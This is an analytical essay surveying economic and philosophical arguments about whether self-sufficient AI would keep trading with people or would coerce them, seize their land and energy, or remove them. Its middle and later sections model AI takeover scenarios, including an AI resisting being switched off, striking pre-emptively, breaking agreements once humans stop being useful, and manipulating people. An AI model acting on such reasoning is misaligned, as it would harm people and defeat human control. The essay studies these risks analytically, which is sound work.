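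A villager who owns that land and energy supply needs to earn only the other $5. One who owns twice as much can rent the spare half to the AI for $15 and live without working. High land prices would ruin tenants and support owners, regardless of their skill at repairs.

Smith gives real cases of markets directing resources away from the people living nearby. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves households short. Historians think that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith accepts that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent it. Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, replies that this argument is now about politics and no longer involves comparative advantage.

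Automation doesn't always make land more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises the price of scarce things exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. Suppose people spend $60 of every $100 on automated goods and $40 on land. If the goods get so cheap that $40 buys all that anyone wants, the other $60 goes to land, and the price of land rises by half. If people instead respond to the lower prices by spending $70 on the goods, only $30 is left for land, and its price falls by a quarter. But an AI that could turn any amount of land and energy into more computing power might always have reason to buy more of them, which is the case Smith worries about.

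### When help is worth less than nothing

Ricardo's argument also assumes that arranging a trade takes no time or effort. Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that an AI could often finish a job faster than it could explain it to a person, even before counting the time needed to find that person and agree on a price. Jobs might also change too quickly for people to learn them.

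Some of these costs are machine time, so they fall as machines get cheaper, but the value of the machine time a worker saves falls too. A villager's hour of work saves the AI 0.4 machine-hours. If explaining and checking that work takes 0.5 machine-hours, the AI loses time by hiring the villager, whatever machine time costs.

Newman's other objection is about quality. He wouldn't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he thinks few companies would let a person drive a delivery van once AI drove more safely. A bad worker wastes their own time and also puts the patient's recovery or the van at risk.

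Critics of the comparative advantage argument use the example of a moody seven-year-old. He has a comparative advantage in something, as everyone does, but a high-tech factory wouldn't take him on even for free and might pay to keep him out. The same could happen to the villagers. Suppose they botch one repair in 100, each botched repair costs $1,000, and the AI almost never makes a mistake. A villager who does two repairs an hour then causes $20 of damage an hour on average. If machine time is worth $100 an hour, the villager saves the AI $40 of it each hour, which is more than the damage, so the villager is worth hiring. If machine time is worth $25 an hour, the saving is only $10, and the AI would do better to turn down the villager's help even if it were free.

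Careful checking could prevent some of the damage, and people could stick to jobs where mistakes do little harm. But those jobs tend to pay badly for the same reason.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to a whole economy under two main assumptions. The first is that some finite amount of computing power can do every kind of work. This includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines, and work such as therapy, where enough extra computing power would make up for the missing human touch. The second is that computing power grows without limit.

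He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more bottleneck work, and if they don't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests that hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

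In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, although the theory seems to imply that AI and people should each stick to their own jobs. Only one side needs to specialise fully. A much larger partner can produce both goods, and its costs then set the price. Restrepo's explanation of why AI would do both kinds of work also applies to the village. If the AI only made panels and the villagers did all the repairs, panels would multiply without limit while repairs stayed at 200 a day. The AI would need more repairs than that, so it would have to do some itself.

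In the simplest version of the model, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output ends up as

output per unit of computing power × (machines' computing power + computing power needed to replace people)

People therefore add to what machines produce, but machines can now increase production without them. Workers earn what the computing power they save could have produced, which is the village's wage ceiling applied to a whole economy. They earn less than this ceiling in supplementary jobs that only people do, because AI would take over any such job if people cost more than the computing power needed to do it.

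As computing power grows, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero even if nobody takes a pay cut. If replacing everyone's work would take ten units of computing power and machines have ten, workers receive half of all income. When machines have 990 units, workers receive 1%, although their pay hasn't changed.

Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, against at most 10^18 for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then account for less than one part in 10^26 of the total. But he puts the total for all the world's machines today at 10^21, so even at his lowest estimate for a brain, 10^15, humanity still has about 8,000 times as much computing capacity. By this measure, machine capacity would have to grow a great deal before labour's share collapses, unless better software lets machines do human work with far less computing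 power than a brain.

### Whether workers gain or lose

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group are better off than they were before AI. If they weren't, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce and earn what they used to. A competitive economy already makes the best use of everyone, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

The zone would need land and energy, however, and would have to outbid AI for them. Restrepo admits that his proof fails if other resources are scarce too, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if AI didn't, he adds, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land as well as their labour. That is reassuring for people as a group, but not for someone who owns no land. If wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, they will also buy less and less of anything whose price rises with the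 economy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, that he compares full automation with no automation. Workers today are somewhere in between and could end up worse off than they are now, even if full automation would still leave them better off than people who had no machines.

They also question whether computing power will keep getting cheaper. By their figures, the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. The fourfold drop that ended the villagers' employment would take about two years at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one. Software has made up for much of this slowdown. By figures they cite, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more computing power would have.

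Other models give different results mainly because they make different assumptions about how far machines can replace people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps one essential physical job that no amount of computing power can do. Labour's share of income then settles at a positive level, which could be 30% if physical work counts for that much in production. AI still depends on people in this case, so the result doesn't describe what happens after dependence ends. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages may rise forever if there is always enough work too complex for machines, but collapse once machines can do everything. Wages could fall earlier if automation outpaced investment.

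Two models from 2026 consider an economy that approaches full automation without reaching it. In one, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, workers' total income can hold up even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, provided that investment or better tools make the remaining work productive enough. For example, if labour's share of output halves every ten years while output doubles, workers' total income stays the same.

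*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models the problem of the filmed worker, whose recorded labour trains a replacement. In the model, wages stagnate in the long run if the economy ends up fully automated. But without new investment, each further halving of the share of tasks that people do takes longer than the last. This slowdown gives people time to buy land or shares while their work still pays, though it doesn't raise the long-run limit on wages.

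### Who is buying the work

Optimists often have human customers in mind. Smith imagines a society so rich that people readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Restrepo expects people to keep jobs in hospitality and live performance. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because audiences value human struggle. Chess players still earn a living, although programs have long played better than they do.

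Spending of this kind shows what people who own AI would buy, but an AI with its own goals wouldn't need services such as haircuts. It may not need people for some jobs closer to AI either. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people remain useful for deciding what AI should aim for and for making the final check on its work, because unchecked work can create legal liability. The paper calls even this advantage "strictly provisional". An AI pursuing its own goals wouldn't need people to choose them, and liability would matter to it only while a court could make it pay.

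If only people buy human work, they need another source of income to pay for what they get from AI. A town whose residents sold haircuts and concerts only to each other, and bought $50 million of AI-made goods a year, would use up savings of $1 billion in 20 years, however hard they worked. Shares in AI companies or rent from land could pay for these goods indefinitely, but the residents would then be living on what they owned. Smith himself worries that AI might one day demand ownership of its own means of production.

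A self-sufficient AI might still have its own reasons to hire people. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin compare the question to whether people would find it worth trading with ants. The AI in Restrepo's model doesn't buy anything for itself, but his wage ceiling doesn't depend on who owns the computers. An AI that owns them can use the computing power a worker saves just as a human owner could, so it has a reason to hire anyone who saves it more than they cost.

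An AI that valued human products for themselves might pay more. Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) studies an AI with a lasting interest in what humanity produces. By contrast, *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model of trade among AI agents and people in which the most powerful agents bring the weaker ones no economic benefit. That can't be true of the village while machine time is limited, since both sides gain there, but it would be true once the AI could get anything the villagers offered more cheaply by running another machine.

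At that stage, villagers with their own fields and solar panels could turn down the AI's wages and live as they did before it came. When a machine-hour costs $10, hiring a villager saves the AI at most $2 an hour, while the AI would earn $15 an hour by using the land and energy that keep the villager alive.

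## When taking pays better than trading

When the land and energy that keep a villager alive are worth more to an AI than the villager's work, the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. The theory of comparative advantage leaves this option out. It assumes each side can turn down a deal and keep what it already has, so nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off.

In Ricardo's original example, England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, two units of each take 360 hours, instead of the 390 needed when each country makes one of each. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on LessWrong, retells this story with a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. He would still have the English make cloth and the Portuguese make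 wine, because that saves 30 hours. But he could keep the whole saving, and the Portuguese could no longer refuse and go back to working for themselves. How well they lived would depend on what he wanted for them. Comparative advantage would still determine who did which job, but not whether the workers gained.

The post responds to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky. He argued against the hope that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily afford to send you but doesn't. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would likewise lose a little energy by leaving a gap for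 the Earth, so it would need a reason to leave one.

Offering to trade for the sunlight doesn't solve the problem. Yudkowsky compares it to trying to sell Bernard Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault values the cookie at $77, he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere.

The comparison with Arnault is incomplete because people already have their sunlight. Arnault doesn't send strangers $77, but he doesn't rob them of it either, since he would lose far more than he gained. An AI would also have to consider what it would lose by taking the sunlight. It could lose a lot if it had to fight a war on the ground first, but it might lose almost nothing if it could finish building its collectors in space, where people couldn't reach them.

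Yudkowsky also writes that Ricardo's law doesn't show that Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The horses post disputes this reading of the law. The law does show that Europeans could gain by trading compared with having no contact, but not that they would gain more by trading than by conquest. A conqueror can sometimes take both the land and the labour.

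### Ants and mosquitoes

People who expect AI to take what it wants often say that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, took the remark literally and concluded that they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase other insects off crops, look for leaks inside walls and carry glue into cracks. People can't get these services by robbing ants, which own little besides dirt and crumbs.

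Grace also estimates whether people could afford to pay the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To estimate how much they could clean, she assumes that a colony of meat ants strips the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria each day. A colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

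This estimate is rough because it combines the cost of feeding a million ants with the output of a colony whose size she doesn't give. A person who could sweep the floor in under nine minutes would also be cheaper than the ants. But she chose sweeping because ants have little advantage at it. They would have a larger advantage at cleaning inside pipes, which no human cleaner can crawl through.

Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. AI will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle won't prevent trade between them.

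Several readers doubted that communication was the only obstacle to trade. Dogs can learn that a trick earns a biscuit, but people still own them and breed them to suit human tastes. Beekeepers move hives as they please, calm the bees with smoke, and replace their honey with syrup. Workers who can follow instructions are easier to deal with, whether they are owned or employed.

Grace concedes that although ants can do many things people can't, people may eventually have no ability that AI lacks. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if ants could talk. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and expects that people might fill niche roles for some time.

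She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If clearing a town by force would cost an AI 40, it could offer the residents up to 40 to leave and be no worse off. One reader replied that if ants demanded payment for leaving a house, the owner would treat it as extortion and refuse. Paying one town might indeed lead other people to settle on land the AI wanted in the hope of being paid to go, and the original residents could only be paid to leave once.

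Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, made a similar argument about mosquitoes during a debate over Krier's trade tool. Both species would gain if people gave mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood and mosquitoes stopped biting people in return. Barnett thinks the obstacle is that mosquitoes can't make agreements, not that people are more powerful. His opponent answered that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if a deal were possible. Barnett replied that eradication would be very difficult and would damage the environment. Technology that made eradication cheaper might also make stored blood cheaper.

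People would have to supply the blood every year but eradicate mosquitoes only once. If the blood cost 10 a year and eradication cost 300, the deal would be cheaper in total for the first 30 years and more expensive after that. It would stay cheaper forever only if losing the mosquitoes did at least 10 worth of damage every year.

Barnett said he wanted only to refute the idea that a much stronger party always prefers to wipe out a weaker one. His example does that, but it doesn't show which option an AI would choose. People also hold land and energy that an AI could use, so it could gain more by removing them than people would by removing mosquitoes.

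In the same debate, Barnett's opponent wrote that Europeans "didn't trade much" with Native Americans. The objection was that the two groups traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, that colonists bought large areas of land, and that wampum, beads made from shells, was at times legal money in Massachusetts. The opponent answered that there was still far more theft than trade. Even if that is true, the history shows that the strong sometimes trade with the weak. It also shows that trade can exist alongside theft, since a colonist could buy furs from people and later take their land.

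### Hiring, forcing or removing

An AI that wants work done can hire people, force them to work, or remove them and do the work itself. The forty technicians at the power plant illustrate the choice. As before, they need 20 a year to live on, managing them costs 10, and the AI would gain 10 a year by seizing their land. Suppose that if the AI hires them, they agree on a wage halfway between the 20 they need and the most it would pay rather than use robots. If it forces them to work, it provides only the 20, but guards cost another 20 and careless or spoiled work costs 10.

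| Yearly cost of robots | AI's gain from hiring | From forcing | From removing | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 40 | 10 | Forcing |
| 60 | 15 | 0 | 10 | Hiring |
| 35 | 2.5 | −25 | 10 | Removing |

On these numbers, the technicians are free and alive only in the middle row. When they are very hard to replace, they can demand a wage so high that guards are cheaper. When they are easy to replace, their land is worth more than their work. The AI could also seize the land and keep the technicians as captives, which would add 10 to each figure for forcing, but this would not change how the technicians are treated under the best option in any row.

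In the top row, the technicians could avoid captivity by accepting 50 instead of 55, because hiring them would then be as good for the AI as forcing them. That 50 is their upkeep plus the 30 that force would cost, and it doesn't rise when their work becomes more valuable. If robots cost 1,000, the technicians could ask for almost all of that from an AI that had to accept a refusal, but only 50 from one that could imprison them. If force worked well, they would have little bargaining power even if the AI depended on them completely.

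*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models when employers use force. The employer first spends money on "guns", which can mean anything from armed guards to confiscated identity papers. It then offers the worker a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses the offer gets whatever life elsewhere is worth, minus the harm the guns do as they leave. The employer sees whether the work succeeds, but not how hard the worker tried.

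For each unit of harm the employer can threaten, it can cut the wage for success by one unit. It pays this wage only when the work succeeds, so the threat saves 0.9 on average if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, but only 0.3 if the worker succeeds three times in ten. Since effort makes success more likely, an employer that wants a lot of effort has more reason to use force. It keeps adding guns until one more unit of threat costs as much as it saves.

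In the model, coercion rises with the value of what workers produce and falls when force becomes more expensive. Workers with worse alternatives suffer more coercion, because it is easier to get effort from them. A coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer, which is a bad sign for anyone forced to work for a very capable AI. Coercion always harms the worker more than it benefits the employer, but the employer has no reason to take the worker's loss into account.

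In this model, cheaper robots would reduce coercion by lowering the value of human work, as happens between the first two rows of the table. Owning land would also reduce coercion, because people could live off it if they refused to work. But an AI could remove that protection by taking the land first, even if it had no other use for it.

These results depend on the employer being unable to see how hard people work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could dictate effort, the amount of force used would no longer depend on workers' alternatives or on the price of what they made. Directed labour comes close to this, since the AI plans each movement and watches it through a head camera. So better options elsewhere might protect workers from an AI less than they protected European serfs, who could run away to a town where no lord was watching them.

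### Sensing, repair and judgement

An AI could easily force a captive to carry a camera through a building, because it could check from the pictures that the captive had gone into every room. It would be harder to force someone to accurately describe a smell or report what a stranger had said in private. If the AI can't check the report, it doesn't know when to punish a false one.

Repair includes work an AI can check by watching and work it can't, since it can see a technician replace a part but can't feel whether the bolt is tight. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coerced workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that make them more valuable to their employer, since more valuable workers face more coercion. Such workers even have a reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. This could help explain why, as the historian Stefano Fenoaltea observed, slavery was common in work that needed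 effort and less common in work that needed care. He found that even on galleys, some rowing arrangements needed skilled oarsmen, and those crews were sometimes free.

Even rare sabotage could make forced repair a bad bargain. If a captive saves the AI 100 on each repair, but one repair in 1,000 ends in sabotage that does 200,000 in damage, the average loss from sabotage is 200 per repair, twice the saving. The AI would do better to pay a willing technician, or to keep captives away from anything important.

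Judgement is the hardest of the three to get by force. An AI asks for advice when it doesn't know the answer, so it may not be able to tell good advice from a lazy guess. It could punish wrong forecasts, but only after learning the outcome, and a frightened adviser might give the answer that seemed safest.

Paying advisers doesn't guarantee their best effort either. If contented advisers gave better advice, an AI would have a reason to treat them kindly, but a weaker reason to free them.

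An AI might also get work without wages or guards by changing what people want. One of Grace's readers argued that something much smarter than people could persuade them to do what it wanted, and that they would believe they were doing the right thing. They would then have less reason to sabotage anything, so persuasion could work even for repair and advice. They would not necessarily be better off, though.

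### What makes taking expensive

Removing people would be less attractive if it took more resources. But the AI would spend most of those resources once, while it could use the land for as long as it lasted. Suppose a seizure uses 1,000 units of resources and brings in 50 a year. After ten years, the AI has recovered only 500, so it loses. After a century, it has brought in 5,000. An AI that plans a long way ahead would therefore be willing to use far more resources on a fight than one that needs results soon.

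How much an AI would lose by taking from people depends on how much damage they could do. People could no longer hurt a self-sufficient AI by refusing to work, but they could still cut its cables or bomb its data centres. Goldstein points out that many of those data centres may be inside cities. People would then find it hard to destroy them without killing other people. The AI would also find it hard to attack those cities without damaging its own hardware, until it had moved that hardware elsewhere.

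People's ability to do damage might also provoke an attack. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it had come to see them as a threat. If an AI valued its own survival at 10,000 and faced a 1% chance each year that people would destroy it, removing them would be worth 100 a year, plus the value of their land. In the inequality, people's power to resist therefore raises both Q, the gain from taking, and F, the losses from taking. Weapons that could only defend a town would raise F alone, but many weapons can also be used to attack.

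Rival AIs could make taking riskier by defending people, or by attacking an AI that had committed its forces elsewhere. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs, to make it harder for them to act together against people. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. But if each AI expects another to take the town's land next year, it gains nothing by leaving the land alone, and may hurry to take it first.

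### War and the size of the share

Fearon's bargaining model of war shows more exactly what people could expect to keep. If a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of the disputed resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any split that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is then better than war for both.

People's share shrinks as the AI gets stronger. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning the same war, it can expect 72% of the resources by fighting and people can expect 8%, so a peaceful split would leave people with between 8% and 28%. If the AI is 99.9% sure to win and the war would destroy only 0.1%, people would get between 0.1% and 0.2%. In theory, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, but in the second case people couldn't live on their share if their upkeep took more than 0.2% of the resources.

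Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight looks weaker in this model because Earth receives such a small share of the Sun's output. If an AI permanently lost even a billionth of that output by fighting people, it would do better to leave them the sunlight that reaches Earth. But its losses from a war would probably be temporary, and it could keep collecting sunlight for billions of years. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the model doesn't apply when one side is far stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill.

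Even between equals, the two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70% chance and people think they have a 60% chance. If fighting would destroy 20% of the resources, the AI expects to get 56% by fighting and people expect 48%. Those add up to 104%, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because nobody has a good way to measure how well an AI would fight and there have been no earlier wars to learn from. People might also see no need to bargain because they assume AI will always obey them.

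The other danger is that AI will grow stronger after making a deal. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched this year, but in each of the next ten years the AI will have a 90% chance of winning a fight. If people fight now, they can expect 40% of the resources in each of the 11 years, or 4.4 years' worth. If they keep the peace, the AI won't let them have more than 28% in any later year, or at most 2.8 years' worth over the ten years. To make up the difference, it would have to give them 1.6 years' worth of resources this year, but there is only one year's worth. The AI could promise them more later, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

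People would therefore have a reason to attack while they still had an even chance, and an AI that expected this might attack first. Goldstein thinks sudden jumps in AI's abilities would increase the danger, because they leave the weaker side little time to find allies or strengthen itself. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and people would become the weaker side if they agreed to let it improve itself.

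Trade makes peace somewhat more likely, because a war would also end the trade. Goldstein notes that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms when it already has a productive trading relationship. But as robots got cheaper, an AI would lose less by ending the trade. Trade would then do less to prevent war, possibly just when people needed it more because the AI had become more confident of winning.

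### Hume's powerless creatures

In 1751, David Hume considered how the strong should treat those who can't resist them. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among people, but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but that justice would place no limits on us and they could own no property. According to *Hume on Resentment*, a study of the passage, these creatures could obey people, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status, but would neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that create rights and duties.

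Hume was partly making a prediction. He believed that people keep rules about property because everyone benefits when others keep them too, so he didn't expect those rules to cover anyone who could neither help nor hurt the people making them. As a real example, he wrote that Europeans had thought themselves so superior to Native Americans that they abandoned justice, and even humanity, in dealing with them. So when he said we would owe weaker creatures gentle treatment, he was describing how we should behave, and he knew that people often didn't.

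In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that morality consists of the limits that self-interested people would rationally accept because each does better when everyone accepts them. He also argued that nobody may use harm they have already done to the other side to get a better bargain, which would rule out using captivity to push down the technicians' wages. But Gauthier accepted that this kind of morality doesn't cover beings with nothing to contribute, and that would include people who were no longer useful to AI.

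Allen Buchanan replied to this kind of theory in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990). He argued that what we owe others can depend on what they are like, including their needs, not only on what they can contribute. A severely disabled child who can never contribute to the economy still has a right not to be killed. If Buchanan is right, an AI that killed people for their land would wrong them even if they were useless to it.

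Buchanan's view is more convincing than Gauthier's as an account of how an AI should treat people, but neither was trying to predict how a powerful being would behave. The models of coercion and war do predict behaviour, but only for an AI that cares only about its own gain. Buchanan's argument would help predict an AI's behaviour only if the AI already cared about treating others justly, or if the argument could persuade it to.

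## What could hold an agreement together once the need has gone

Even an AI that cares only about its own gain might keep an agreement it could profit from breaking, if breaking it meant losing all future agreements with the same people. Economists study this as repeated cooperation.

Suppose the AI at the power plant gets c each year while it keeps its agreement with the technicians. If it breaks the agreement, it gets g that year, and the technicians never work for it again. From then on it gets s each year, its stand-alone payoff. Let d be the weight the AI gives to next year compared with this one, so that at d = 0.9, ten units next year count for as much as nine now. Keeping the agreement forever is worth c/(1 − d) to the AI, and breaking it is worth g plus d × s/(1 − d). The AI does at least as well by keeping it if

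d ≥ (g − c)/(g − s)

With g = 10 and c = 6, the AI always gains an extra 4 in the first year by breaking the agreement. Its later losses depend on how well it does alone.

| Stand-alone payoff (s) | Loss in each later year | Lowest weight (d) at which the AI keeps the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |

Robots move the AI down this table. The technicians' only threat is to walk out, and that threat weakens as the AI does better without them. At s = 6, the agreement would hold only if the AI valued next year as much as this one, which no party that discounts the future does.

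The row above is more encouraging, because a very patient AI, with d at 0.99, would keep the agreement to save just 0.1 a year. An agreement could therefore outlast dependence for as long as people stayed slightly useful. But if the AI could also seize the technicians' land and earn from it every year, s could rise above c. No amount of patience would then save the agreement, and a more patient AI would have more reason to break it, because it would put more weight on future income.

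The formula also assumes that one breach ends all cooperation. If the AI cheats one town and the other towns go on working for it, s hardly falls. To punish the AI, people in the other towns would have to find out about the breach and give up their own wages. An employer who cheated a worker on RentAHuman in February still had about 170 applications for every place filled.

The same condition applies to people, with their own payoffs. If they come to rely on AI for food and medicine, they would do worse on their own. That would make them most reliable as partners just when the AI was becoming least reliable.

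### When both sides know the date

Suppose everyone knows that the robots will be ready at the end of year ten. Until then the AI gets only 1 a year without the technicians, and afterwards it gets 6 with or without them. In year ten it gains 4 by breaking the agreement and loses nothing later, so it will break it. The technicians expect this and have no reason to keep their side that year. But if cooperation is going to fail in year ten whatever happens, neither side can lose future cooperation by breaking the agreement in year nine, so it fails then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The AI ends up with 1 a year for ten years when it could have had 6, and the technicians lose their wages.

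This unravelling needs strong assumptions. Both sides must know the date, each must expect the other to reason this way, and in any single year each must be better off breaking the agreement, whatever the other does.

If nobody knows when the robots will arrive, there is no last year to reason back from. If they have the same chance of arriving every year, the agreement holds as long as the AI's patience, d, multiplied by the chance that it will still need the technicians next year, is at least 0.44. With d at 0.95, the agreement survives any yearly chance of arrival up to about 53%. However, an AI that was designing the robots would know more about the date than the technicians did. If only the AI knew the date, the technicians would keep working, and the AI would keep the agreement until the last year and then break it without warning.

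Uncertainty about the other side's character can also help sustain an agreement. In 1982 David Kreps and three other economists showed that cooperation can last until near a known end if each side sees even a small chance that the other is committed to answering cooperation with cooperation. People might believe there is such a chance with an AI, but the AI would have to care about preserving that belief.

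### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein hope the law can keep the series of bargains going. *AI Rights for Human Safety* begins with present law, under which an AI is its maker's property. The maker has reason to switch off an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to resist. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing, so each does better by attacking whatever the other does. Threatening punishment would do little to deter the AI, since it already expects to be switched off.

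A right not to be deleted might help, but only within a narrow range of payoffs. If a lone attacker gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right works. People would have to give the AI at least 1,000 of what they gain by exploiting it to make it prefer obeying to attacking. That would leave them with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AI alone.

Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court can enforce that contract, but no court could enforce a treaty against all-out war, because there might be no court left afterwards. In Salib and Goldstein's model, every such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have had by attacking.

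That total doesn't discount later trades. Adding more trades can't always make up for discounting, although a footnote suggests it would. If each trade counts for 0.999 as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Each trade has to count for at least 0.9994 as much as the one before. With one trade a year, that rules out an AI that discounts the future by more than 0.06% a year. With one trade a day, the limit is about 20% a year, which is much easier to meet. Salib and Goldstein's argument needs a great many contracts, and they expect billions.

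In the model, an attacker also forfeits everything it has already earned. In a three-round example in the appendix, peace gives each side 12, while an AI that attacks in the last round ends with 10. If it could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would end with 18. A real attacker probably would keep most of its earlier earnings. It would then compare the 5,000 from attacking with the trades still to come, and for peace to hold, at least 1,667 trades would always have to remain. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation in their main model depends on the series having no fixed end.

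So the outcome depends on how long AI benefits from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein give no date for when this would end, but they think the benefit could last long after AI surpasses people at every task. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it always has a better use for its chips than controlling robots to repair its servers, and it hires people to do the repairs. This works as long as the AI is short of something that people don't need to live, such as chips. If it were short of energy, they write, it would do better to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

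Salib and Goldstein add that a more capable AI might solve its energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, leaving it short only of chips. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could probably build chip plants too. Once machine time is cheap enough, hiring a person costs more than it saves, as happened to the villagers. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would do little good after that. For rights to keep working, the chip shortage would have to last even though the AI would be trying to end it.

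Rights could also give an AI time to grow too strong to be worth bargaining with. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights the conflict would come anyway, and sooner. They would attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons and not self-improving without human oversight. Penalties would match the power an AI stood to gain from an offence, since many offences would do no immediate harm. Fines could deter an AI that owns property, but only while somebody could still collect them.

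### Living as retired owners

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) doesn't expect people to go on working once robots far surpass them. He argues that they could live on what they own, provided that the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. He asks readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. They would want to be safe from theft, but wouldn't much mind whether the locals wanted their skills or shared their values. An Econlib post on a conversation with Hanson records his view that machines would push wages down to subsistence for people and robots alike, though the few remaining humans might still live well.

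AIs would need a reason to leave human property alone. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else's property would then look unsafe, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason to respect the property of people who did no work.

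This argument gets stronger as people's share of the economy shrinks. If people own 1% of all property and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to their own wealth, each AI becomes about 1% richer. An AI that joins the seizure should expect a net loss if joining raises its chance of later losing its own property by more than about one percentage point. If people own only 0.01%, an extra risk of one in 10,000 is enough to deter it. But the AIs that organised the seizure might keep most of the proceeds, and some human property, such as land in a useful place, might be worth more to them than its market price.

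The best objection is that AIs could keep property law among themselves and stop applying it to people. If every AI understood that only humans would lose their property, taking it wouldn't make any AI's property less safe. Before 1865, planters in the American South could trade land under dependable property laws that barred enslaved people from owning anything.

Assadi accepts that AIs might settle on a rule like this, but he doubts that "AIs against humans" would be an obvious dividing line if many kinds of AI had grown up inside mixed organisations. He notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, though it is far more sophisticated than he is. Denying AIs rights would make the line more obvious, because it would give them all the same grievance. But the ice cream seller has a government to protect him, and people might not have one after giving up control of the world.

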